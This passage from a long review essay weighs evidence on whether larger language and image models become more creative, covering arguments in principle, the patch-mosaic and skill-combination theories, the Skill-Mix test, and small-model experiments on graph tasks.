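2. A model that predicts their writing well enough must therefore reproduce their reasoning in some form.
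3. Models predict better as they scale.
4. With enough scale, models will therefore reason like the best scientists.

A tiny reduction in a model's average loss could make it much more likely to produce a new idea. Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens and its new idea depends on ten of them. One model gives each of those ten a probability of 0.001, and a better model gives each 0.9. The loss on each of the ten falls from 6.9 to 0.1, but the average loss over the whole paper falls by only about 0.007. The chance of producing all ten rises from practically zero to about 35%.

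Prediction may also be a poor way to learn this skill. In the calculation above, the ten important tokens make up a thousandth of the paper, so training rewards a model far more for getting the ordinary text right. Papers also leave out most of the search that led to the result. And a model that accurately predicts physicists will usually sound like an ordinary physicist. If only one physicist in 10,000 would have had a certain idea, the model should give that idea a probability of roughly one in 10,000.

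Sanderson raised a similar worry on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that a valuable connection between distant fields is by nature an unlikely continuation of a text, so it is unclear what would encourage a model to make it. Patel replied that the loss function matters less than the data and tasks developers choose for training. Models trained on problems that require knowledge of two fields should learn to look for such connections. That is plausible, but the improvement would then come from better data or post-training rather than from model size.

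Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow. If he is right about generalisation, models that get better at predicting existing papers may not get better at producing ideas that no paper contains.

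### Recombination and the training data

The software engineer Sean Goedecke rejects the view that prediction rules out new ideas in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* He argues that people also get ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, so if recombination doesn't count as creativity, people aren't creative either. The technology writer Jon Udell, quoted in Willison (2024), also thinks most creative acts recombine known ideas, but he doesn't expect language models to produce the few that are genuinely novel.

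Patel suggests that even general relativity may be a recombination of special relativity and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. But according to Zahavy, Einstein turned to that geometry in 1912, five years after the equivalence principle had led him to look for a new theory. Sanderson gives the similar example of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which connects elliptic curves with modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop the theories of both before anyone could connect them. The argument from recombination is therefore good support for combinatorial creativity in models but much weaker support for transformational creativity.

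The training objective does not restrict a language model to repeating its training data, though critics sometimes say that a model can only output what was in that data. The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to its training text. When a prompt begins like a passage in that text, the lowest loss comes from continuing as the passage did, but the objective doesn't specify a right continuation for a new prompt. Language models also give every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in principle they can produce any text.

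But a program that types random letters can also produce any text. Goedecke makes a related point about search, noting that a random number generator attached to a program that checks for primes will find primes, but nobody would call it inventive. No argument in principle can establish how often a model produces good new ideas, which is the useful question.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

The independent writer Gwern answered Patel's original question in *LLM Daydreaming*, before the discoveries of 2026. He suggests that language models differ from human researchers in two ways that matter. Their parameters are frozen after training, so the models cannot learn from what they have just worked out. He compares them to people with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and he knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. Models also run only when someone is using them, while people often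 have ideas when their minds wander.

He proposes a background process that would run as follows:

1. Software picks two concepts at random from the system's memory.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software adds the best results to the memory, where later rounds can combine them with other concepts.

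Gwern argues that considering concepts in pairs is probably enough, because the result of combining two concepts can be stored and later combined with a third. But a memory with a million concepts has about 500 billion pairs, and almost all of them are useless. The search is also hard to narrow, since the most valuable connections may be between the most distant concepts.

Gwern calls the cost a "daydreaming tax". He guesses a ratio of 20 to 1 as a rough upper bound, based on humans. For language models, he thinks a good solution might cost a hundred times as much per task as running the model alone. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, and he expects AI companies to use daydreaming mainly for research and to produce training data for smaller, cheaper models.

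The proposal depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. Suppose one pair in 10,000 leads to a valuable idea, and the critic accepts 90% of the valuable ideas and 1% of the worthless ones. Out of a million pairs, it would accept 90 valuable ideas and about 10,000 worthless ones. For even half of the accepted ideas to be valuable, it could accept only about one in every 11,000 worthless ideas. Current automatic judges of research ideas seem far less accurate than that. Mistakes would also spread, because accepted ideas become material for new ones, and Gwern himself asks whether the results would need outside review.

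The unit-distance result shows that a model working on a famous problem can make an important connection without daydreaming. Gwern's loop is meant to find connections that nobody knows to ask about, so it is more relevant to Patel's new demand for interesting problems.

### Which arguments concern size

Only Amodei's argument gives a reason to expect creativity from scale itself, and it applies to more data and training compute as well as parameters. Sutton's argument is about the training objective, and Zahavy's is mainly about what models learn from. If either is right, size alone is not enough, and it could still be insufficient for some other reason even if both are wrong.

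| Argument | What it mainly concerns | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Models know a great deal but cannot connect it (Patel, 2023) | Skill as opposed to knowledge | A discovery that connects known ideas; by Patel's own account, this has happened |
| Language models cannot invent physical axioms (Zahavy) | Learning from text without physical simulation | A model trained only on text proposes an axiom as new as the equivalence principle, without hints |
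| Imitation cannot produce discovery (Sutton) | The training objective | A model trained only to imitate reliably picks out its own valuable new ideas, with no verifier or human to help |
| Insight needs costly background search (Gwern) | Inference compute and learning after training | A frozen model regularly offers valuable insights that nobody asked for, at ordinary cost |
| Better prediction brings scientific reasoning (Amodei) | Scale | Loss keeps falling with scale, but success per attempt at discovery does not rise |

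Hassabis's proposed test, with its 1911 cutoff, would not settle the dispute with Zahavy. Einstein had the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training text would already contain it. A model that then derived general relativity would mostly be doing work that Zahavy thinks current models could plausibly do. A test of Zahavy's claim would need training text that ends before 1907.

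## Mathematical theories of how generative models produce new combinations

Mathematical theories are narrower than the arguments in principle. They address how a model that learns to match its data can produce something that is not in the data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) explains how image generators assemble new pictures from pieces of their training images. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) explains why language models should combine more skills at once as scale increases. Both theories take the pieces or skills as given, so they cover only combinatorial creativity.

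### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

When a program trains a diffusion model, it adds noise to a training picture *x* to make a noisy picture *y*:

*y* = *a* × *x* + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

When *b* is close to 0 the picture is almost clean, and when *b* is close to 1 it is almost pure noise. Several training pictures could have led to the same *y*. The estimate of the original with the smallest average squared error is therefore a weighted average of all the training pictures *x*ᵢ:

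best estimate of the clean picture = Σ *w*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*y* − *a* × *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*b*²)

The double bars stand for distance, so ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. Each weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that *x*ᵢ was the original, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers usually express the same information as the *score*, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable:

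score = (*a* × best estimate − *y*) / *b*²

During generation, software follows the score as the noise level falls. Many training pictures have similar weights at first, but at lower noise levels, small differences in distance produce large differences in weight. If one training picture is closer than another by 2 units of squared distance, it has about 7 times the other's weight at *b*² = 0.5 and about 500 million times at *b*² = 0.05. Each step towards the closest picture also increases that picture's weight, so the process ends with a copy of it.

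A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly from a finite set of pictures would therefore only reproduce them. Real diffusion models produce new pictures because they fail to learn the optimal score function. A theory of their creativity has to explain why this failure produces sensible new pictures rather than rubbish.

### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. Two properties of this design prevent the network from learning the best score function.

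One is *locality*, which means that at each step the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of nearby pixels. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score under this restriction. It is the same weighted average as before, except that each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it matches the corresponding patches in the training pictures. Distant parts of the new picture can therefore resemble different training pictures.

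The other property is *translation equivariance*, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. It holds because the network uses the same filters everywhere, and it means the network has no direct information about a pixel's position. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training pictures, but with locality it allows a patch from anywhere in any training picture to appear anywhere in the new one.

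Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They prove that every pixel in a finished picture has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch most similar to the pixel's surroundings. Neighbouring patches must match where they overlap, so the mosaic looks coherent at close range.

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the theory allows any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. In a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, colouring each of the 16 pairs of columns black or white already gives 65,536 pictures.

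Kamb and Ganguli then tested the theory on networks trained on four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and celebrity faces. They computed pictures directly from the formula and the training set, and compared them with what the trained networks produced from the same starting noise. This required no further training, but they had to measure the patch size in the trained networks, where it shrinks as generation proceeds. In their abstract, they report a median *r*² between theory and network of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each collection, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their detailed results give a range of 0.90 to 0.96.

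The theory predicts individual pictures and not just averages, which is unusually strong evidence for a theory of a neural network. Networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or shirts with an extra sleeve, and the formula produced even these errors from the same noise. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one side of the picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves there already are. Three-legged trousers are new but not valuable, so the mechanism produces novelty without ensuring value, which creativity also requires.

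### Networks with attention

Most modern image generators also use attention, which breaks the assumption of locality by letting the estimate for one part of a picture depend on any other part. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a network that had attention layers, the median *r*² on 100 pictures of everyday objects fell to 0.77. The perfect learner, which only copies, scored 0.48 on the same pictures. In the most common type of result, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic that the formula predicted into a recognisable object, and the theory does not explain how.

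Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found that the patch theory describes networks with attention much better early in training. Agreement peaked at a median *r*² of about 0.85 to 0.93 after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. This suggests that these networks first learn something like a patch mosaic, then longer-range structure. The longer-range structure probably accounts for much of what makes a picture good, but nobody has a comparably precise theory of how networks learn it.

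### Model size, data and copying

In Kamb and Ganguli's formula, the generated pictures depend on the training set and the patch size, not on the number of parameters. A convolutional network restricted to small patches would therefore not start copying whole pictures just because it had more parameters. A network that can use the whole picture lacks this restriction, so it could copy them.

Hunt and colleagues derived how large the patches can be before copying starts. A patch leads to copying when it carries enough information to single out one training picture from all the others. Singling out one of 50,000 pictures takes log₂ 50,000, or about 16 bits, and one of 5 million takes about 22 bits. For a given noise level, the largest safe patch width grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Going from 50,000 pictures to 5 million would therefore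 allow patches only about 19% wider. They found that generated pictures are best near this limit, because smaller patches leave out useful information. However, their theory doesn't model how networks learn, so it can't predict when a particular network will reach the limit.

Training experiments fill part of this gap. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained diffusion models with 3 million to 201 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 pictures. Every model they describe produced new pictures at first and later started copying its training pictures. The number of training steps before copying began was proportional to the number of training pictures. At that rate, a model that began copying after 100,000 steps on 2,048 pictures would begin after about 49 million steps on a million pictures. Larger models began copying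 sooner, but before that point they produced better pictures than smaller models.

Large models therefore need not copy if training stops early enough. Marion and Wu report that Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. independently reached this conclusion in 2025. With large training sets, the cost of training alone would normally lead developers to stop long before copying became common.

The boundary between copying and novelty also depends predictably on model size. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on between 10 and 100,000 photographs. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Each model had a critical number of training photographs, which was higher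 for larger models. Well below that number, almost every output was a copy. At a quarter of it, about half were, and just above it, none were.

Just above the critical number, the pictures were new but blurred, and they became more realistic only with more data. Pai and colleagues then used the three smaller models to predict what the largest would do with 250,000 photographs. They correctly predicted that it would not copy, and they predicted picture quality to within 15% of the measured value.

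*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such thresholds arise because a model copies when storing as many training examples as it has room for gives a lower training loss than learning the true pattern behind them. In experiments with artificial data, this rule predicted the model size at which copying took over.

In these image models, then, novelty does not emerge with model size. Enlarging a model without adding data brings it closer to copying its training images, and adding data counteracts this. A larger model does produce better images, provided that training stops in time. Someone who enlarged both the model and the dataset could easily credit the model's size with an improvement that partly came from the data.

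The standard quality measures would not show whether a model is copying its training pictures. One of these, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Marion and Wu found that such measures gave nearly the same result whether the real pictures were from the training set or unseen, even after a model had started copying. They caution that their findings may not hold for larger models and datasets. All the models in these experiments are tiny compared with commercial image generators.

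### Combining skills in language models

Arora and Goyal do not analyse how a language model learns. They start from a measured relation between scale and loss, and ask what a lower loss implies about skills. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models the relation is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 comes from language itself, since even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The rest is *excess loss*, which Arora and Goyal link to misunderstanding. Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each reading a 50% chance has an excess loss of log 2, or 0.69, on that question.

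The formula shows how a small drop in total loss can hide a large drop in misunderstanding:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Total loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.81 | 0.20 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.73 | 0.12 |

Increasing parameters and data tenfold halves the excess loss, though it lowers the total loss by only 7%. Increasing only the parameters tenfold reduces the excess by less than a fifth. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would not halve the excess, because the data term alone contributes 0.16.

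The argument from excess loss to combined skills runs as follows:

1. Text consists of short pieces, and understanding each piece takes several skills drawn at random from a long list.
2. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of the pieces. Because the skills are mixed at random, these mistakes can't all fall on a large share of the skills, so the model must be fairly competent at most of them.
3. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the excess loss halves, and the model misunderstands about 5% of the pieces.
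4. Now join the pieces in pairs. At most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake.
5. Each pair of pieces takes twice as many skills as a single piece, and one can treat these as a random set of skill pairs. The larger model is therefore in the same position with pairs of skills as the smaller one was with single skills, so the conclusion of step 2 applies to pairs.

Another tenfold increase gives sets of four skills, and a third gives sets of eight. The predicted number of skills thus doubles with each tenfold increase in both parameters and data, which takes roughly a hundred times the training compute. Arora and Goyal prove this as a minimum under their assumptions, so real gains could be larger. The improvement is gradual, and one could predict it from the loss of smaller models, so it would not count as emergence by Wei and colleagues' definition.

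This is relevant to creativity because the number of possible combinations is so large. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8.25 trillion sets of five. RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, has at most about 50 billion sentences. If each sentence showed a different set of five skills, the collection would still cover only 0.6% of the sets. A model that handled even a tenth of these sets would have to be combining skills in ways it had never encountered. The count depends on the passages being short, because a long passage that uses 20 skills contains 15,504 sets of five.

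### Weak points of the theory

The assumption that skills mix at random is doubtful, because writers combine skills for reasons, which makes some combinations common and others almost nonexistent. A scientific discovery may well depend on a rare one. Arora and Goyal also assume that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions closely track its excess loss. They show that questions with a related property exist, but admit that these are fairly artificial.

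The theory also defines competence narrowly, as understanding text of the same general kind as the training text. Arora and Goyal say that this does not include performance on a different kind of text. It also does not include combining more skills than a typical piece of text requires. Within these limits, the theory can explain why a model copes with an unfamiliar mixture of familiar skills, but it gives no reason to expect a model to invent a skill that is missing from the theory's list.

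Even for combinations, the theory does not predict progress in a particular subject. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, science and mathematics, but cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each one. A model's overall loss could halve while its loss on scientific papers fell much less.

The theory also implies that the kind of training data matters as well as the amount. At the same error rate, text that demands more skills per passage gives a stronger guarantee of competence. College-level text should therefore teach skills more efficiently than primary-school text, if the loss falls equally fast on both. Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had tested this.

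### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. Arora and Goyal were both on the team, so it was not an independent check. Several skills are drawn at random from a list of 101, along with a topic from a list of 100, and the model must write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. One task asked for three sentences about dueling that include a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to complete a task with four skills.

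Meta's LLaMA-2 chat models share the same training data and method, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. The table shows their results with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure uses the best of three attempts, and a text that was off topic, made no sense or was too long counts as zero.

| Model | Full marks, two skills | Full marks, three skills | Share of skills shown, two skills | Share of skills shown, three skills |
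|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 37% | 25% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4, size undisclosed | 94% | 68% | 96% | 88% |

The share of skills shown rises steadily with model size, but the rate of full marks on three skills stays close to zero at all three LLaMA-2 sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues described this pattern, in which a strict scoring rule hides gradual progress. Yu and colleagues state that larger LLaMA-2 models did better on every measure, but the 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on three skills slightly more often than the 70-billion-parameter one. The difference was three percentage points on 100 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

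These results are only a loose test of the predicted doubling. The prediction applies when parameters and training data both increase tenfold, but the largest LLaMA-2 model has ten times the parameters of the smallest and the same training data. Yu and colleagues judged that performance dropped off at two skills for the smallest model and at three for the other two. One would expect less than a doubling from increasing parameters alone, but the measure is too coarse to confirm the theory. Larger models also didn't always do better across model families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Xwin-LM, with 70 billion.

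Scores depended heavily on which model graded the answers. The smallest LLaMA-2 model earned full marks on 5% of the two-skill tasks when GPT-4 graded them, and on 53% when the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model did. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and considered GPT-4 the more reliable judge, but five researchers who graded some answers also disagreed widely with one another.

Yu and colleagues also estimated whether GPT-4 had produced combinations missing from its training data. They removed the 17 most common skills and estimated how often the remaining skills and topics appear in RedPajama. If skills occur independently, the expected number of texts showing a given set of five skills on a given topic is at most

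0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So the collection would contain at most about 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% under a stricter grading rule, which means more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. With six skills, the collection would contain at most about 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

The six-skill result is more convincing than the five-skill result. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, and if it were just twice the size of RedPajama, it could have contained enough five-skill combinations to account for all the successes. With six skills, even a collection 50 times larger would not be enough. But Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills. The percentages also seem to rest on very few successes. If the researchers filtered their original 100 tasks, as their description suggests, about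 40 five-skill and 30 six-skill tasks would have remained, which implies about five successes with five skills and two or three with six.

Far stronger models have since replaced all of those in the test, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method also cannot isolate the effect of model size, because Yu and colleagues found in preliminary work that extra training on example answers raises scores too. A more controlled test is to train small language models on artificial tasks, such as graph problems, where the experimenter knows exactly which combinations the training data contained.

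## Controlled experiments on small language models

Researchers using artificial tasks can train models of several sizes on the same data and in the same way, so that only the number of parameters differs. A short program can check each answer, so they don't need human or AI judges.

These experiments lack realism because the tasks involve no knowledge of the world, the experimenter sets both the problem and the rules, and the models are tiny by commercial standards. The experiments can test combinatorial creativity and simple forms of exploratory creativity, but not whether a model can change the rules of a field or choose a good problem.

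### Siblings and triangles

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks that resemble inventing a riddle. One of its examples is "What kind of music do balloons like? Pop." Whoever invents this riddle has to think of the answer before writing the question, because the answer connects balloons with music.

In the sibling-discovery task, the model has to learn a hidden graph, a network of points joined by links, in which 5 parents have 500 children each. In the main experiment, the model trained on 50,000 triplets, each made up of two children followed by the parent they share, and had to produce new triplets that fit the graph. About 624,000 different triplets are possible, so the training data covered at most 8% of them.

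In triangle discovery, the model must name three points, all linked to one another, from a graph of 999 points. The training data contains single links and some of the triangles. The task is harder because three links have to fit together at once. Nagarajan and colleagues compare it to finding a feedback loop in biology or economics, where A promotes B, B promotes C and C promotes A.

The score for either task is

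creativity score = different outputs that are valid and not in the training data / all outputs

In one illustration, a model produces eight triplets. Three don't fit the graph, two copy training examples and one repeats an earlier output, so the score is 2/8. The experiments used 1,024 outputs for each test.

Two further tasks represent exploratory creativity. The model writes a shuffled list of links between points that, put in order, would form a closed loop in one task and a line in the other. The same arrangement with different points counts as a repeat, so the model has to find new arrangements.

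### Why next-token training may be short-sighted

In next-token training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it predicts the parent, it already has both children and only needs to look up the parent they share. Models learn this shortcut quickly and then predict the parent almost perfectly, so training does little to teach them the natural way to build a triplet, which is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children.

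The model still has to predict the second child from the first. The graph has only 2,500 parent-child links but about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings, so learning the pairs directly would take far more data than learning the links. A network could in principle infer the first child's parent internally and then pick another of that parent's children. The argument is therefore about how much data a model needs, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training data grows.

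They tested the explanation by putting the parent first in each triplet, which removes the need to plan ahead. Next-token training then did better, as they predicted, but still did worse than training to predict several tokens at once on the original order. The shortcut is therefore probably not the whole problem.

Their main multi-token method is *teacherless training*, which replaces the correct earlier tokens with placeholders so the shortcut no longer works. They fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, with a mix of teacherless and next-token training. On the two discovery tasks, Gemma's creativity score was nearly five times as high as with next-token training alone, even though they chose a learning rate that favoured next-token training.

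Another experiment used a diffusion model for text, which starts with every token masked and fills in the sequence over many steps. With 90 million parameters, it scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. The results were similar at about 400 million parameters.

The next-token models lost most of their points by copying. In one sibling-discovery experiment with an 86-million-parameter model, the creativity score peaked after about 10,000 training steps and then fell, although the model's outputs remained varied. With teacherless training, the score kept rising and overtook the next-token score at around 20,000 steps. Marion and Wu's image models also began copying when trained for too long.

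These results suggest that creativity depends partly on the training objective. They don't isolate the effect of size, because Nagarajan and colleagues did not set out to compare sizes and fine-tuned a Gemma model that had already been trained on ordinary text. But size may matter indirectly. Teacherless training helped the 2-billion-parameter model a great deal and the 86-million-parameter model little or not at all, perhaps because this objective is hard for small models to learn.

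It is also uncertain how far the gains carry over to real text. When Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned models to summarise news articles, multi-token training made the summaries only slightly more varied at a given quality, and only in some models. But summaries leave little room for originality, so this was a weak test of the idea.

### Random seeds

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting the randomness at the beginning of the text instead of in the choice of each token. In *seed-conditioning*, every training example starts with a meaningless string, such as ten random capital letters, and the trained model receives new strings at test time.

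With these seeds, models produced varied and original answers even when the software always chose the most probable token. Without them, Gemma scored close to zero under ordinary random sampling because it kept repeating very few answers. Longer seeds worked better. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a seed lets a model settle on one idea at the start instead of having to keep many possible ideas open at every token, but they say they do not understand why the method works.

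Part of the advantage of seeds came from a software setting that limited the 86-million-parameter model to the 50 most probable tokens at each step, far fewer than the number of points in the discovery graphs. Without that limit, seeds no longer beat ordinary sampling on the discovery tasks. Seeds also didn't help the diffusion model or make news summaries more varied.

*Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) reports that, on the same four tasks, changing how tokens are picked from a trained model changed its creativity score considerably. Biasing the choice towards a simpler predictor's guesses raised scores on the discovery tasks, while biasing it away from them raised scores on the construction tasks. A scaling study that uses only one way of picking tokens could therefore underestimate what some of its models can do.

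### Creativity as a walk through a graph

Nagarajan and colleagues' score counts every valid new answer as equally good. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) designed a task that measures degrees of novelty and utility, and used it to compare models of different sizes. The results here come from the paper's first version (September 2025). Later versions report a different study, based on a benchmark called KOMBINE.

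The graph has 17,576 concepts, named AAA to ZZZ, and 52,728 random links. Each link has one of 26 labels for different relations between concepts. Each prompt specifies a start concept, an end concept, labels the answer must include and labels it must avoid. The model answers with a walk, a chain of links from the start to the end. The task is similar to a researcher's search for a chain of mechanisms that connects a drug to a disease.

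The models trained from scratch on every single link and on many longer problems with solutions. The test used only pairs of start and end points that were missing from the training data. Schapiro and colleagues score a walk as follows:

novelty = *a* × *h* + *b* × average of −log *w*

utility = (1 + *c* × *I*) × (1 + *d* × *X*) if the walk is valid, and 0 if it is not

creativity = novelty × utility

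Here *h* is the number of steps, and *w* is how common each step's label is, so long walks with rare labels count as more novel. *I* and *X* are the numbers of required and forbidden labels in the prompt. The experimenter chooses the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

Suppose all four weights are 1 and a walk has three steps, with label probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the values of −log *w* are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00, which average 2.0. Adding the number of steps, 3, to this average gives a novelty of about 5.0. If the prompt has one required and one forbidden label, a valid walk has a utility of 2 × 2 = 4 and a creativity of about 20. Breaking either constraint reduces both to 0.

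The formula leaves out some of what people mean by novelty and utility. It doesn't compare a walk with the training data, so a model could score well by joining stretches of walks it had memorised. It also gives higher scores to walks with pointless detours. If the walk in the example went back along its last link and then forward again, it would have five steps, a novelty of about 7.4 and a creativity of about 30, but no new connections.

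Utility depends on the prompt as well as the answer. The same three-step walk would have a creativity of only 5 if the prompt contained no constraints.

### What changed with size

Schapiro and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. Creativity rose with both model size and training compute. All the models made 16 passes through the data, so the larger ones also used more compute. Three sizes this far apart can't show whether the rise was gradual or contained a jump.

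Creativity also depended on a model's depth, which is its number of layers, and its width, which is how many numbers represent each token within a layer. At 100 million parameters, creativity was highest with around 8 layers and much lower with 2 to 4 layers or with 12 or more. At all three sizes, the best models were between 200 and 300 times as wide as they were deep. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that shallow models can't follow a long chain of connections and that narrow ones can't represent enough different concepts.

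Model size still varied somewhat in this comparison. The experiments kept depth times width roughly constant, but a Transformer's parameter count grows approximately with depth times the *square* of width, so going from 4 layers to 12 cuts the number of parameters to about a third. The deepest models' poor results could be partly due to their smaller size, but that can't explain why the shallowest models did badly.

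The errors also changed with model size. In the two smaller sizes, nearly all failed answers contained a concept or link that does not exist in the graph. At 100 million parameters, these errors fell sharply, and invalid paths became almost as common among the failures. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that larger models make subtler mistakes. But they report each type of error as a share of all failures, so a drop in nonexistent concepts and links would raise the share of invalid paths even if the number of invalid paths stayed the same.

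### The novelty-utility trade-off

Their most pessimistic result is that novelty fell at all three model sizes as they added constraints, and larger models did no better. They take this as a sign that the trade-off is a basic property of today's language models, and their abstract says it casts doubt on the models' long-term creative potential.

Lav Varshney, one of the team, had published a mathematical limit in 2019 on how novel and useful the results of combinatorial creativity can be at the same time. The limit exists partly because requiring an idea to be useful usually rules out the most novel one. Such a limit also applies to people, so it can't show that language models are less creative than scientists, who have to make their ideas work too.

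The limit also does not explain the experimental result very well. Schapiro and colleagues built the test from a shortest path between two concepts, then required only labels on this path and forbade only labels off it. The original path therefore remained a correct answer however many constraints they added, and no valid answer could be shorter. A model that had found this path without constraints could have given it again under five constraints with no loss of novelty.

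The fall in novelty must then have other causes. The models may have failed more often on long routes, cut them short with invalid steps or chosen more common labels. If failure on long routes was the main cause, the result mostly reflects reliability, and a small improvement in reliability at each step could greatly increase success, as in the 20-step example of a discovery. The lack of improvement between 1 million and 100 million parameters is only weak evidence against this.

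The training method may also have discouraged novelty. The example solutions came from breadth-first search, which normally finds the shortest valid path, whereas the novelty formula gives longer paths higher scores. At test time, the software always picked the most probable token and produced only one answer per prompt. The experiment was therefore a poor test of how novel the models' best answers could be.

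### From 100 million parameters to frontier models

Schapiro and colleagues propose that the trade-off may explain the ideation-execution gap, the drop in ratings when someone carries out an AI-generated research idea. In their analogy, forbidden labels stand for unrealistic assumptions and unaffordable experiments, while required labels stand for proper baselines and detailed plans. They suggest that the trade-off might also affect frontier models, since it persisted at 100 million parameters.

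GPT-3, released in 2020, had 1,750 times as many parameters as the largest model Schapiro and colleagues tested. Even the smallest model in Du and colleagues' study, which found that some abilities appear only once the loss is low enough, was three times as large as that model. A lack of improvement below 100 million parameters is therefore weak evidence about what happens at hundreds of billions. Schapiro and colleagues list the size limit and the synthetic data among their study's limitations.

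Another problem is that the graph is random, so knowing that AAA links to CCC does not help a model predict any other link. It has to memorise each one separately. Scientific knowledge has far more structure. A chemist who understands why one reaction fails can rule out many similar reactions without having read about them. Larger models may be better at learning such regularities, but the experiment could not test this because its graph had none.

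Nobody appears to have repeated the study with larger models. The closest evidence comes from studies of full-scale language models, which test different skills and don't vary size alone. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) describes a test in which models list words related to a cue but as different from one another as possible. The more basic models gave the most varied words but the least relevant ones, while advanced models balanced the two better. This looks more like trading some novelty for utility than overcoming the trade-off between them.

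*CreativeBench* (2026) reports that scaling helps models combine ideas more than it helps them explore. If this holds up, Schapiro and colleagues chose the type of creativity most likely to improve with scale, and model size might have an even weaker effect on exploratory creativity.

The trade-off also appears among the answers of a single model. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), a language model suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, and its more original answers tended to be less useful, with a correlation of −0.49. This accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness, so answers can still be both original and useful. Adjusting the model's parameters to favour novelty made its answers less useful. A combined measure of originality, surprise and utility rose by 15%, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

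## Creativity tests across model sizes and generations

AI companies often release a language model in several sizes, trained on similar data with similar methods. Comparing the sizes within such a family is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on models that people use, although developers may adjust post-training for each size. Three of the studies below tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and their results differ on how much creativity improves with size.

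### Programming problems

*CreativeBench* started from 196 Python programming problems and used GPT-4.1 to turn them into two sets of harder ones. The 1,308 problems in the combination set came about as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 merged code from different areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms, into a single program.
2. Software ran the program to confirm that it worked, and recorded its outputs to use as tests.
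3. GPT-4.1 wrote a description of a problem that the program would solve.

The 551 problems in the exploration set are ordinary problems with restrictions added. One model solved each problem, and another banned something the solution relied on, such as a particular operator. They repeated these steps, adding to the bans each time, until the first model could no longer find a solution.

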